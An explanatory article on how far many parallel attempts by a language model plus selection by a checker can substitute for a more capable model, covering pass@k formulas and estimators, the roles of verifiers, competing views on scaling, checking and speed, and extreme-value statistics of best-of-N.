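# Many attempts, one kept: how far parallel trials and selection can stand in for a more capable AI

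## What it means to make many attempts and keep the best

Repeated sampling means running an AI system many times on the same task and keeping the best result. It can improve results without changing the system. This can work because a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, composes text piece by piece and picks each piece partly at random, so the same request may produce a wrong answer on one run and a correct one on the next. Engineers consider the method a form of "test-time compute", meaning computation used to run a finished model rather than to train it.

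An early demonstration is *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes short programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one program per problem. When the researchers drew 100 programs per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them worked, the figure rose to 70.2%.

### The parts of the procedure

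The procedure needs a source of attempts, a checker and a rule for choosing. An attempt is one complete try at a task. For a short question, it is a single answer. For an agent, which is a model that works in steps and uses tools such as a code editor, it is the whole session. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models repair faults in real software and counted everything from the description of the fault to the finished repair as one attempt.

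The checker, which much of the literature calls a verifier, is whatever judges an attempt. For Codex it was a set of unit tests, on average 7.7 per problem. A unit test is a small program that runs the candidate code on chosen inputs and compares the output with the right one. For a mathematical proof it can be a proof checker such as Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. In other cases it may be a second model that assigns scores, a human expert or a laboratory experiment.

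Best-of-N selection means making N attempts and keeping the one that gets the highest score from a checker. Some tasks are graded, and only the highest score counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, used 12 tasks on which a program could score every submission, and several of the tasks asked for code that runs as fast as possible on a graphics chip. A pass-or-fail task, such as writing a valid proof, is the special case in which the only scores are 0 and 1, so any attempt that passes can be kept.

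Two measures are common for pass-or-fail tasks. The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Coverage doesn't measure whether anyone could have found the successful attempt among the failures. Chen and colleagues compare it to having an oracle who already knows the unit tests pick the attempt.

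### Coverage for a single problem

Suppose that one attempt at a certain problem succeeds with probability p, and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. Coverage is what remains:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 2%, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so coverage is 18%. A hundred all fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so coverage is 87%. Coverage at first rises almost in proportion to the number of attempts, with ten giving about nine times the coverage of one. It then flattens, and a second hundred attempts raise it only to 98%.

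If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is zero, no number of attempts helps. A language model in principle gives every possible text some tiny probability, so, as Brown and colleagues note, unlimited sampling would solve everything. But p can be so small that no practical number of attempts is likely to succeed. In their tests on programming contest problems, the Pythia models, an older family with little training on code, produced no correct program in 10,000 attempts per problem.

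The formula applies to one problem at a time. Chen and colleagues print three sample problems that a single Codex program passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten attempts, the chance that at least one passes is almost 100% for the first problem, 84% for the second and 5% for the third. With a hundred attempts, the third reaches 39%. Coverage for a whole set of problems is the average of the coverage for each one. Putting the average success rate into the formula instead gives a figure that is far too high. If every problem in the Codex set had the average 28.8% chance of being solved on a single attempt, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, but even a hundred attempts left about three in ten unsolved.

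### Estimating pass@k from a pool of runs

Nobody knows p in advance, so an evaluator makes n attempts, counts the c successes and estimates from those. Chen and colleagues showed that putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. If one of five runs succeeded, for example, the formula with p = 1/5 gives a pass@2 of 1 − 0.8², or 36%. But five runs form ten different pairs, and four of those pairs contain the success, which gives 40%. The formula gives a lower figure because it draws with replacement, so the same failed run can turn up twice in a pair, whereas two real attempts are always separate runs.

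The remedy is to count subsets. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

The fraction is the share of all groups of k runs that contain only failures. In the small case it is 6/10. The correction can be large. With p = 2%, a pool of 200 runs and k = 100, the naive estimate averages about 80%, while the true value is 87%. Chen and colleagues used pools of 200 runs per problem for values of k up to 100, and Brown and colleagues later adopted the same formula.

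The same method works for tasks graded on a scale. Wang and colleagues take every subset of N runs from a pool and average the best score from each. In their example, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9, so the expected best score is 5.4 for one run, 7.1 for two and 9 for all five.

All of this assumes that the n runs are separate attempts at the same task. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that use the number of test cases for a single program as n. Ten tests of one program still measure only one attempt, so the resulting number is not a pass@k.

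### Longer attempts, votes and teams

Extra computation can also go into one longer attempt. The model takes more reasoning steps before it answers, and each step can build on the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) calls this "serial" test-time compute. The accuracy of the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model on mathematics questions rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, or word pieces, it could use for thinking. Independent attempts each start from nothing, so the fortieth cannot use what the first 39 found, but an early mistake in one attempt cannot spoil the others.

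Majority voting also starts with independent attempts, but it has no checker, so the user returns the most common final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) treats this as the standard case of parallel scaling. Voting needs the correct answer to be the most common, whereas coverage needs it to appear only once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, a hundred attempts contain a correct answer 87% of the time, but typically only about two are correct. They lose the vote unless each wrong answer appears even less often, and adding more votes does not help. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable when it is usually right, but does little to bring out a rare success. It also requires answers that can be compared directly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.

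When agents work as a team and exchange findings, Wang and colleagues count the whole team as one attempt and score it by the best submission from any member. Ten separate teams therefore count as ten attempts, and best-of-N selection can pick among them.

The best-known team result is from September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of agents settled whether the motion of a fluid that starts smoothly can break down, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages on the way to the solution. Because these agents worked as a team, they do not count as 10,000 separate attempts. The separate groups come closer to independent attempts, since OpenAI gave them different versions of the problem and encouraged different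 approaches. But staff later gathered the most useful insights from each group and passed them on, after which the groups were not independent either.

Public reports use "parallel" for nearly all of these. In Anthropic's "parallel test-time compute", which is close to the plain sense, a vote or a scoring model selects one of many independent lines of thought. With a scoring model and the computation of 256 samples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Anthropic plotted the vote, the scoring model and pass@N as separate lines. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) uses "parallel thinking" to mean majority voting with the same number of tokens as one long chain of reasoning. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* uses the same phrase for a system that goes beyond independent attempts by revising and combining ideas along the way. Understanding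 AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes many agents splitting up a single task as parallel processing.

By itself, the word means only that several things ran at the same time. To interpret a score, a reader also needs to know whether the runs exchanged information, how the final answer was chosen, and whether customers get the same arrangement. Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code* calls the presentation of one set of scores arguably misleading, because some of them came from sampling several answers and keeping the one an internal scoring model rated highest, a setup that users could not access.

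### Why selection can look like intelligence

Three solvers work on the same problem. The first makes one attempt, with an 87% chance of success. The second makes a hundred attempts, each with a 2% chance, and the third makes a thousand, each with a 0.2% chance. With a reliable checker to pick out a correct attempt, each solver delivers a correct solution roughly 87% of the time. An observer who sees only that solution cannot tell which solver produced it, because the solution does not show how many attempts failed.

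Brown and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system of the time repaired 43% with one attempt at each. Someone who saw only the lists of repaired faults would have thought the weaker system was the stronger one.

The record of failures distinguishes the cases, both in how many attempts went into each problem and in how many problems there were. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems the model had faced at about 4,000, so about 9% yielded a result. This is also selection, but among problems rather than attempts, and it would make the published list look stronger than the model's average performance even if the model had tried each problem only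 once.

The evidence suggests that the results came from a strong solver rather than from many attempts per problem. OpenAI says that almost all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average computation per result as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is too little for thousands of long attempts but could be enough for some. OpenAI has described the Pro setting of its earlier model GPT-5 as using parallel computation, so what looks like one attempt from outside may contain several. Leech and colleagues point out that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

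Even the people who run such a system may be unable to say exactly how much of a result is due to the model and how much to the use of many agents. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Understanding AI, gave the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof and the underlying model most of the rest. This estimate is an informed judgement, not a measurement. Brown also said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but that OpenAI had not run the comparison because of the expense.

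### Three conditions

To stand in for a better solver, many attempts must first differ in useful ways. A hundred copies of the same wrong answer are no more useful than one, and the coverage formula fails if the attempts tend to go wrong together. Developers can increase variation by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random each choice of text is. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 was best for a hundred. The higher setting made the programs more diverse, which helped because only one of the hundred had to work.

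Keeping the best attempt also requires a way to recognise it. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems within 100 attempts. When the researchers instead chose the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, without using the unit tests, the choice was correct for only 44.5%. Even when a checker exists, it may be faulty and select a wrong result, known as a false positive.

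The last condition is that the total cost is tolerable. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 50 at p = 2% and 500 at p = 0.2%, and every attempt has to be checked as well as generated. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) adds that once the easy problems are solved, each further one often requires exponentially more computation. Fifty attempts may still be cheap if each costs a cent and the checking is automatic. If an expert has to spend a day checking each candidate, even a much more expensive model that succeeds on the first try is likely to be cheaper overall.

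## Three views of what many attempts can buy

Nobody disputes that a hundred attempts with a 2% chance each will usually include a success, but people disagree about how much this helps on problems that matter. On the scaling view, making more attempts is another way to make AI more capable, alongside larger models and more training. On the checker view, the limit is whatever judges the attempts, because a success can't be used if nobody recognises it. On the speed view, working in parallel gets more done sooner but adds little on problems that need a long chain of ideas, each building on the last. Many people accept parts of all three views and differ mostly about which limit is reached first.

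### The scaling view

The oldest precedent is natural selection. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, and most do nothing or do harm. The few helpful ones spread because their carriers leave more offspring, and over many generations this process has produced eyes and wings without a designer. A language model's attempts are far better than random mutations, so selection among them ought to need far fewer. But the comparison is weakened by the fact that evolution works in rounds, each starting from the survivors of the last, while best-of-N selection is a single round.

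The psychologist Donald T. Campbell extended the scheme to thinking in a 1960 *Psychological Review* article on "blind variation and selective retention". He argued that all creative work has two steps. The mind produces variations that are blind, meaning it does not know beforehand which will succeed, and then retains those that pass some test. If Campbell was right, creative intelligence already consists of trial and selection, so the method is not an inferior substitute for it.

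His article set off half a century of controversy, with philosophers and psychologists on both sides, according to *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021). Gabora (2013) objected to Campbell's model, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch affects the standard by which the artist judges the next, so the artist is not choosing from a set of competing sketches. This objection doesn't apply to independent attempts by a language model, because every attempt starts from the same request and is judged by the same checker. The objection is stronger for research, where a failed attempt often teaches people that they were asking the wrong question.

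Economists came to study parallel attempts through weapons planning. At RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, Nelson (1959) asked in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* when a buyer should fund several rival designs for the same thing. He concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the buyer wants a large advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. According to RAND's abstract of the memorandum, a buyer may sometimes do well to develop several systems completely, test them all and order only the best. In a follow-up article in 1961, Nelson credited the idea to many RAND colleagues.

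For example, suppose a working design is worth 1,000, each project costs 10, and projects succeed independently with probability p. Another project helps only if all the others fail, so the nth project adds 1,000 × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) in expected value. The buyer should fund it as long as that exceeds 10, which means funding six projects if p = 50% and twenty-two if p = 10%. At p = 10%, doubling the design's value to 2,000 raises the number to twenty-nine.

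Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, also found that it is generally worth running more parallel paths when the benefits are larger and when any one path is less likely to succeed. But once p falls below 1% in the example with a design worth 1,000, even a single project costs more than its expected return.

Attempts by language models cost so little that engineers could try many and keep the best on a scale no aircraft buyer could afford. DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022), a system for programming contests, generated huge numbers of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the problem's sample tests. Brown and colleagues report that its performance was still improving at a million samples per problem.

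Brown and colleagues proposed repeated sampling as "another axis for scaling" language models. They observed that developers had invested heavily in scaling up training but usually let the finished model make only one attempt. In their tests, coverage grew so regularly with the number of attempts that they suggested it might follow laws like those relating a model's performance to its training computation. If such laws hold, a developer can forecast how much coverage ten times as many attempts will add, and can sometimes choose a weaker model with many attempts over a stronger model with one.

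The paper's title alludes to the monkeys who, given unlimited time at a typewriter, would eventually produce any text. The comparison understates the model's contribution. On a keyboard with 30 keys, the chance of typing a particular 20-character line at random is about 1 in 3 × 10^29. A language model can succeed within hundreds or thousands of attempts because training has concentrated its attempts near sensible answers. The defensible form of the scaling view is therefore that many attempts help a model solve problems it can already nearly solve.

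Some practitioners argue that wasted attempts are acceptable if one succeeds. *The Post-Agentic World* (2026), a blog essay, describes ten agents working on one bug. Nine fail or duplicate each other's work, and the tenth produces a change that passes every test. The essay counts this as a win, arguing that failed attempts cost almost nothing while a stalled project is expensive. Programmers long ago accepted wasted computer memory for a similar reason.

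*Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists parallel agents as another thing developers can scale, in addition to training data, training compute and test-time compute. AI companies were already doing this in 2025. For example, Grok 4 Heavy runs several agents on the same task, according to Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025).

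The most ambitious version concerns AI research itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that current systems excel at. In both, he says, great persistence uncovers many easy gains. He expects AI to soon make the same sudden progress in improving AI that it made in mathematics.

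Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an affordable budget and a reliable checker. In their tests without an automatic checker, the usual ways of choosing among attempts soon stopped improving. They also acknowledge that they tried only the simplest arrangement, in which every attempt gets the same prompt and none learns from the others. Attempts that differ more or use feedback might produce larger gains.

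### The checker view

Selection can produce a correct proof only if at least one of the attempts is correct. If each attempt is correct with probability p, the chance that any of N attempts is correct is at most N times p, so no selection method can succeed more often than that. With p = 0.1% and a hundred independent attempts, a perfect checker selects a correct proof 9.5% of the time. A checker that picks at random selects one 0.1% of the time, the same as a single attempt. The quality of the checker determines where the result falls between those figures. People who hold the checker view therefore expect the gains to be concentrated where checking is easy and reliable.

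Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong results also limits how much repeated sampling can achieve. When someone samples until a program passes its tests, the chance that the program really works depends on the model and the tests, not on the length of the search. If a stronger model's first attempt is right more often than a weaker model's passing programs are, the weaker model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes.

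Stroebl and colleagues say the ceiling does not apply to proof checkers, because they do not accept false proofs. When a checker wrongly rejects a good result, the user can draw more samples. Their experiments cover only programming, and they grant that more attempts may stay worthwhile where a wrong result does little harm.

Good checkers are easiest to find for tasks that are much easier to check than to do, which is the subject of Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a person can propose a new diet in one sentence, but testing it would take years. People can make a task easier to check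 by preparing, for example, an answer key or a thorough set of tests in advance.

Wei, an AI researcher, proposes a "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution;
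- solutions can be ranked, rather than only passed or failed.

Wei's example of a problem with all five properties is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. Google's AlphaEvolve, which he describes as a very clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems of this kind. In 2025, he predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem with these properties in the next few years.

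Without a way to rank solutions, the other four properties may not be enough. A random 20-character password has all four, since a computer can test guesses instantly, in bulk and without error. But a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it came, and no practical number of guesses is likely to succeed. Easy checking therefore helps only if the attempts already have a fair chance of success or the checker can show which failures came closer. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks also lack a graded score, but models usually have a fair chance on those to begin with.

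In *Verifiability* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing. He argues that in the 1980s, the best sign that a computer would take over a job was that someone could specify it as fixed rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. The best sign now is that a machine can verify the result. An AI system can practise such a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward. AI improves rapidly at tasks that allow this kind of practice, but lags behind in creative and strategic work. Karpathy uses this to explain the "jagged" frontier of AI, meaning its mixture of great strengths and odd weaknesses.

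Wei and Karpathy are writing mainly about training, which uses a checker differently from best-of-N selection. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a checker rewards the good ones, and the developer's software adjusts the model to make similar attempts more likely. The developer pays for the failed attempts during training, and the user gets a model that succeeds more often on the first attempt. The checker view predicts rapid progress in mathematics and programming, but such progress does not show that people got the results by selecting from many attempts. It could equally mean that they now need fewer attempts.

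Karpathy amended the argument in a 2026 interview (*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*). He now thinks the unevenness depends on both what a machine can verify and what AI companies care about. Chess play improved a great deal between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which he attributes to the large amount of chess data OpenAI had added. He also granted that people can make almost everything verifiable to some extent, and suggested that a council of AI judges might produce reasonable results even for writing.

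That concession makes the distinction one of degree, which depends on how far people can trust such judges. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reported in 2026 that measurable gains were still larger in code and mathematics than in writing or consulting. OpenAI's rumoured "universal verifier" had not appeared.

Whether a task looks checkable can also depend on the models that attempt it. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* gave 12 models, spanning three years, the same piece of research to reproduce. The earliest models' attempts were so far from correct that a check would have had nothing to grade, and anyone judging the task by those attempts would have thought it impossible to verify. A field that seems impossible to check automatically today may therefore become checkable as models improve.

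### The speed view

Two factories can make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team. The economist Phil Trammell starts from this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell argues that extra researchers speed up progress only to the extent that people can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

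Trammell argues that researchers cannot simply run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. An AI model with 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions even if each parameter could have only two values. Just storing them would take a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe. Any real search has to leave out nearly all the possibilities, so researchers need earlier results to decide where to look.

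When work depends on earlier results, extra workers cannot always shorten the wait. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

Parallel attempts can save the time spent on retries, but they can't shorten a single attempt. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. Each step takes an hour and succeeds 80% of the time, and mistakes show only in the finished result. One attempt gets through all ten steps about 11% of the time. An agent that started again after each failure would need about nine attempts on average, or nearly four days. With twenty agents working in parallel, there is a 90% chance that at least one succeeds within ten hours. Even twenty thousand agents would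 still need those ten hours, because the steps have to be done in order.

The futurist Ramez Naam goes further in a 2026 essay on agent swarms, arguing that more agents help people solve many problems faster but are much less useful for solving harder ones. He ranks the possible returns from best to worst. In the best case, separate jobs can scale in proportion, so twice as many agents do twice as much work. In the second, output grows as a power of the input. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with an exponent of 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. In the third, returns are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output. In the worst case, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

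Naam places the clearest evidence about larger teams of agents on the bottom two rungs. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents become much better at dividing problems up. How discouraging such a curve is depends on the value of the gain, as in Nelson's economics. Solving a few more problems in every hundred may not justify ten times the cost if the problems are routine, but it might if one of them is a famous open question.

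OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents worked on, looks like a counterexample. Naam replies that the number of agents shows only how many AI researchers OpenAI ran, and that someone still has to measure what the additional ones contributed. Noam Brown's low estimate of the agents' share of the credit supports Naam, but the proof can't settle the question without a comparison run using fewer agents.

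Neither author claims certainty. Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change. In an earlier post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he wrote that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could well be the next to do so.

Trammell is more optimistic about the overall effect. He expects automated research to accelerate technology greatly and thinks it will probably still produce an explosion in technological progress, though limits on parallel work might delay it. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But for now, their similarity is a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers will eventually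 be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams.

### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over how fast the best result improves with more attempts. Brown and colleagues expect regular gains over a wide range of attempt counts, while Naam expects the gains to fade quickly on hard problems. The answer depends partly on how varied the attempts are, because if they share the same mistakes, improvement will level off however good the checker is.

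The checker view depends on the selection gap, the difference between coverage and the success rate of the attempt the checker chooses. If the gap widens as the number of attempts grows, the extra successes go unused. If better tests and AI judges can keep the gap small outside mathematics and programming, the scaling view would hold for many of the tasks that the checker view now excludes.

Even where selection works, a stronger model can be cheaper than many attempts with a weaker one. *The Post-Agentic World* treats failed attempts as nearly free, but anyone choosing between the two options has to compare their full costs, including the cost of checking.

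Repeated rounds of selection might overcome some limits of a single round, as they do in evolution, by letting each attempt build on earlier winners. But they also bring back the waiting that Trammell describes, and a faulty checker may pass its errors from one round to the next.

The remaining question is who checks the winning results. An automatic checker can reject thousands of failures in minutes, but a person may still need days to confirm that a result that passes is correct and answers the intended question. For a new diet, as in Wei's example, the check takes years.

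## How fast the best result improves as attempts are added

Whether extra attempts keep improving the result can largely be calculated from how single attempts perform. On a graded task, the gain depends on how widely the scores of single attempts vary, and above all on how often very high scores occur. On a set of pass-or-fail problems, it depends on how many problems have a success rate close to zero. The calculations below assume independent attempts and a checker that makes no mistakes, so they describe the best case.

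### Scores that follow a bell curve

Suppose that the scores of single attempts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures spread, and about two thirds of scores lie within one σ of the mean. The expected best score from N attempts is then

expected best = μ + σ × a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is no simple exact formula for a_N, but a computer can find it by numerical integration. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of N draws. The bell curve is symmetric, so half that distance is the expected maximum, which gives 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. The same method gives 3.24 for a thousand and 3.85 for ten thousand.

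If a model's programs score 50 on average with a standard deviation of 10, the best of ten attempts should score about 65, the best of a hundred about 75, the best of a thousand about 82, and the best of ten thousand between 88 and 89. The last nine thousand attempts add about 6 points, compared with 15 for the first nine extra attempts. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, which is the worst case in Naam's ranking of returns.

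The best score rises slowly because scores become rare so quickly as they get higher. About one attempt in 44 scores more than two standard deviations above the mean, one in 741 more than three, and one in 31,600 more than four. The best of N attempts tends to lie near the level that one attempt in N exceeds, so moving it from two standard deviations to three takes about 17 times as many attempts, and moving it from three to four takes about 43 times as many. *Whether or Where?* (2026) derives a general rule that raising the top score by one standard deviation means multiplying N by roughly e^(a_N), which grows with a_N, the typical top score from N attempts in standard deviations above the mean.

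The same arithmetic shows how many extra attempts a weaker model needs to match a better one. Suppose a second model's scores have the same spread as the first's but average 60 instead of 50. The second model's best result in ten attempts is about 75, which the first model needs about a hundred attempts to reach. The second model's best result in a hundred attempts is about 85, which the first needs about 2,500 to reach. To match the second model's best result in 2,500 attempts, the first needs about 170,000. The gap in average score stays at 10 points, but the first model needs about ten times as many attempts in the first case and about seventy times as many in the last.

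Many writers replace a_N with the approximation √(2 ln N), which has the right form for enormous N but is too high for any N that matters here. It gives 2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten attempts, and 4.29 instead of 3.85 for ten thousand. Reaching an expected maximum of 4.29 takes about 63,000 attempts. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls the approximation "hopelessly inaccurate" in small samples. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, urge people to abandon it unless N is extremely large. They found a far better estimate in the level that one draw in 1.78 × N exceeds, which is 3.86 for ten thousand draws.

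Some evidence suggests that a bell curve describes the highest scores fairly well, and those are the scores that matter here. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) had a small Llama model complete two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times each, and a second model scored the results. The bulk of the scores was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Li and colleagues therefore forecast best-of-N from a small sample by fitting a normal curve to its highest scores and putting the fitted μ and σ into the formula above. The scores are a model's estimates of answer quality, and real quality may have a different tail.

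### Heavy tails and ceilings

Other distributions can behave very differently. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the rescaled maximum of a large sample can approach only three types of distribution. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies this to language models. Best-of-N selection depends only on the highest scores, so the three types cover most cases, whatever the shape of the rest of the distribution. Roughly, one type covers tails that thin out as fast as the normal curve's or somewhat more slowly, another covers heavy tails, and the third covers many scores with a ceiling.

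In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are rare but far larger than in a normal distribution. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) studies a venture-capital firm that received 3,631 proposals over 11 years, evaluated about 700 of them closely and invested in 35. The firm turned away another 66 promising proposals because its staff had no time. The paper estimates the value of those 66 using a tail index γ, which is zero for a normal distribution and larger for heavier tails. If a firm multiplies the number of candidates by α, the value of the best ones grows by a factor of α^γ.

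Returns on shares in newly listed companies had an index of about 0.4. If the value of the proposals had a similar tail, evaluating 9% more of them would have raised the value of the chosen 35 by about 3.5%, or roughly $5 million for an average portfolio of $151 million. That would have more than paid for the extra staff time. The researchers found that with a light tail, the gain may be too small to justify the cost. The rule also requires the extra candidates to be as good on average as the first ones, which is easier to ensure with repeated runs of one model than with business proposals.

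Scores with a ceiling behave the opposite way. If a score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the expected best of N attempts is 100 × N/(N + 1). With ten attempts it is already about 91, so more attempts can raise it by only about 9 points. The best score approaches the ceiling more slowly when few attempts come close to it. For example, if the share of attempts within distance x of the ceiling is proportional to x³, reducing the remaining distance tenfold takes a thousand times as many attempts.

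| Attempts | Normal scores: standard deviations above the mean | The approximation √(2 ln N) | Heavy tail with γ = 0.4: best compared with the best of ten | Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1 | 90.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.5 times | 99.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 6.3 times | 99.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 16 times | 99.99 |

How much selection helps depends on the shape of the upper tail of the results, and the average score reveals little about that shape. A program's speed has a ceiling because the hardware can only work so fast. The value of inventions seems to have a heavy tail, judging by patent research that de Treville and colleagues cite. If the ideas that models propose have a similar tail, generating thousands of them could be worth much more than generating thousands of versions of the same routine program, provided someone can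 identify the valuable idea.

The tail is also the hardest part of a distribution to measure. The same patent research found that a curve fitted to all the data tends to understate a heavy tail, because the data include few extreme values. A developer can therefore estimate the average result fairly well from twenty attempts, but can learn little from them about the best result in ten thousand.

### Why a set of problems differs from a single problem

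Each added attempt at a single pass-or-fail problem cuts the chance that all of them fail by the same proportion, so that chance falls exponentially. The unsolved share of a set of problems, such as the Codex set, falls more slowly because some problems are harder than others.

Suppose attempts succeed 2% of the time on half the problems in a set and never on the other half, so the average success rate is 1%. A hundred attempts at each problem solve 87% of the first half and none of the second, so coverage, the share of problems solved at least once, is 43%. If attempts succeeded 1% of the time on every problem, the average would be the same, but coverage would be 63%. With a thousand attempts at each problem, coverage is 50% for the mixed set and almost 100% for the uniform one. After a hundred attempts, 88% of the unsolved problems in the mixed set are ones that no number of attempts will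 solve, so further attempts are largely wasted.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that computing coverage from the average success rate never underestimates it, and overestimates it whenever the problems differ in difficulty. The paper also proves that as the number of attempts grows, coverage approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving.

Ignoring differences in problem difficulty can cause large prediction errors even with a few runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compares 16 models that each ran five times on the same programming problems, and measures the share of problems each model solves in every run. Predictions of this share are wrong by about 34 percentage points on average if they treat all the problems as equally hard, but by only about 1 point if they use a two-parameter curve that lets difficulty vary and is fitted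 to the same five runs.

### The measurements of 2024

Brown and colleagues carried out the best-known measurements, on five sets of problems:

- GSM8K, school-level mathematics word problems;
- MATH, harder mathematics word problems;
- MiniF2F-MATH, problems that call for a formal proof in Lean;
- CodeContests, problems from programming contests;
- SWE-bench Lite, faults in real software that a model can repair by editing a single file.

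On the first four benchmarks, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 per problem. All three models did worse than GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, when given one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts they all passed GPT-4o's single-attempt score.

Weak models made the largest proportional gains. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

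On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues report that coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 29.6% with five and 56% with 250. The gain was roughly 20 percentage points per tenfold increase up to five attempts, and about 16 from there to 250. Making 250 times as many attempts did not quite halve the share of faults left unrepaired, which fell from 84% to 44%. The measurement is also partly noisy, because the tests gave inconsistent results on the same repair for 11.3% of the faults. Leaving those faults out produced similar results.

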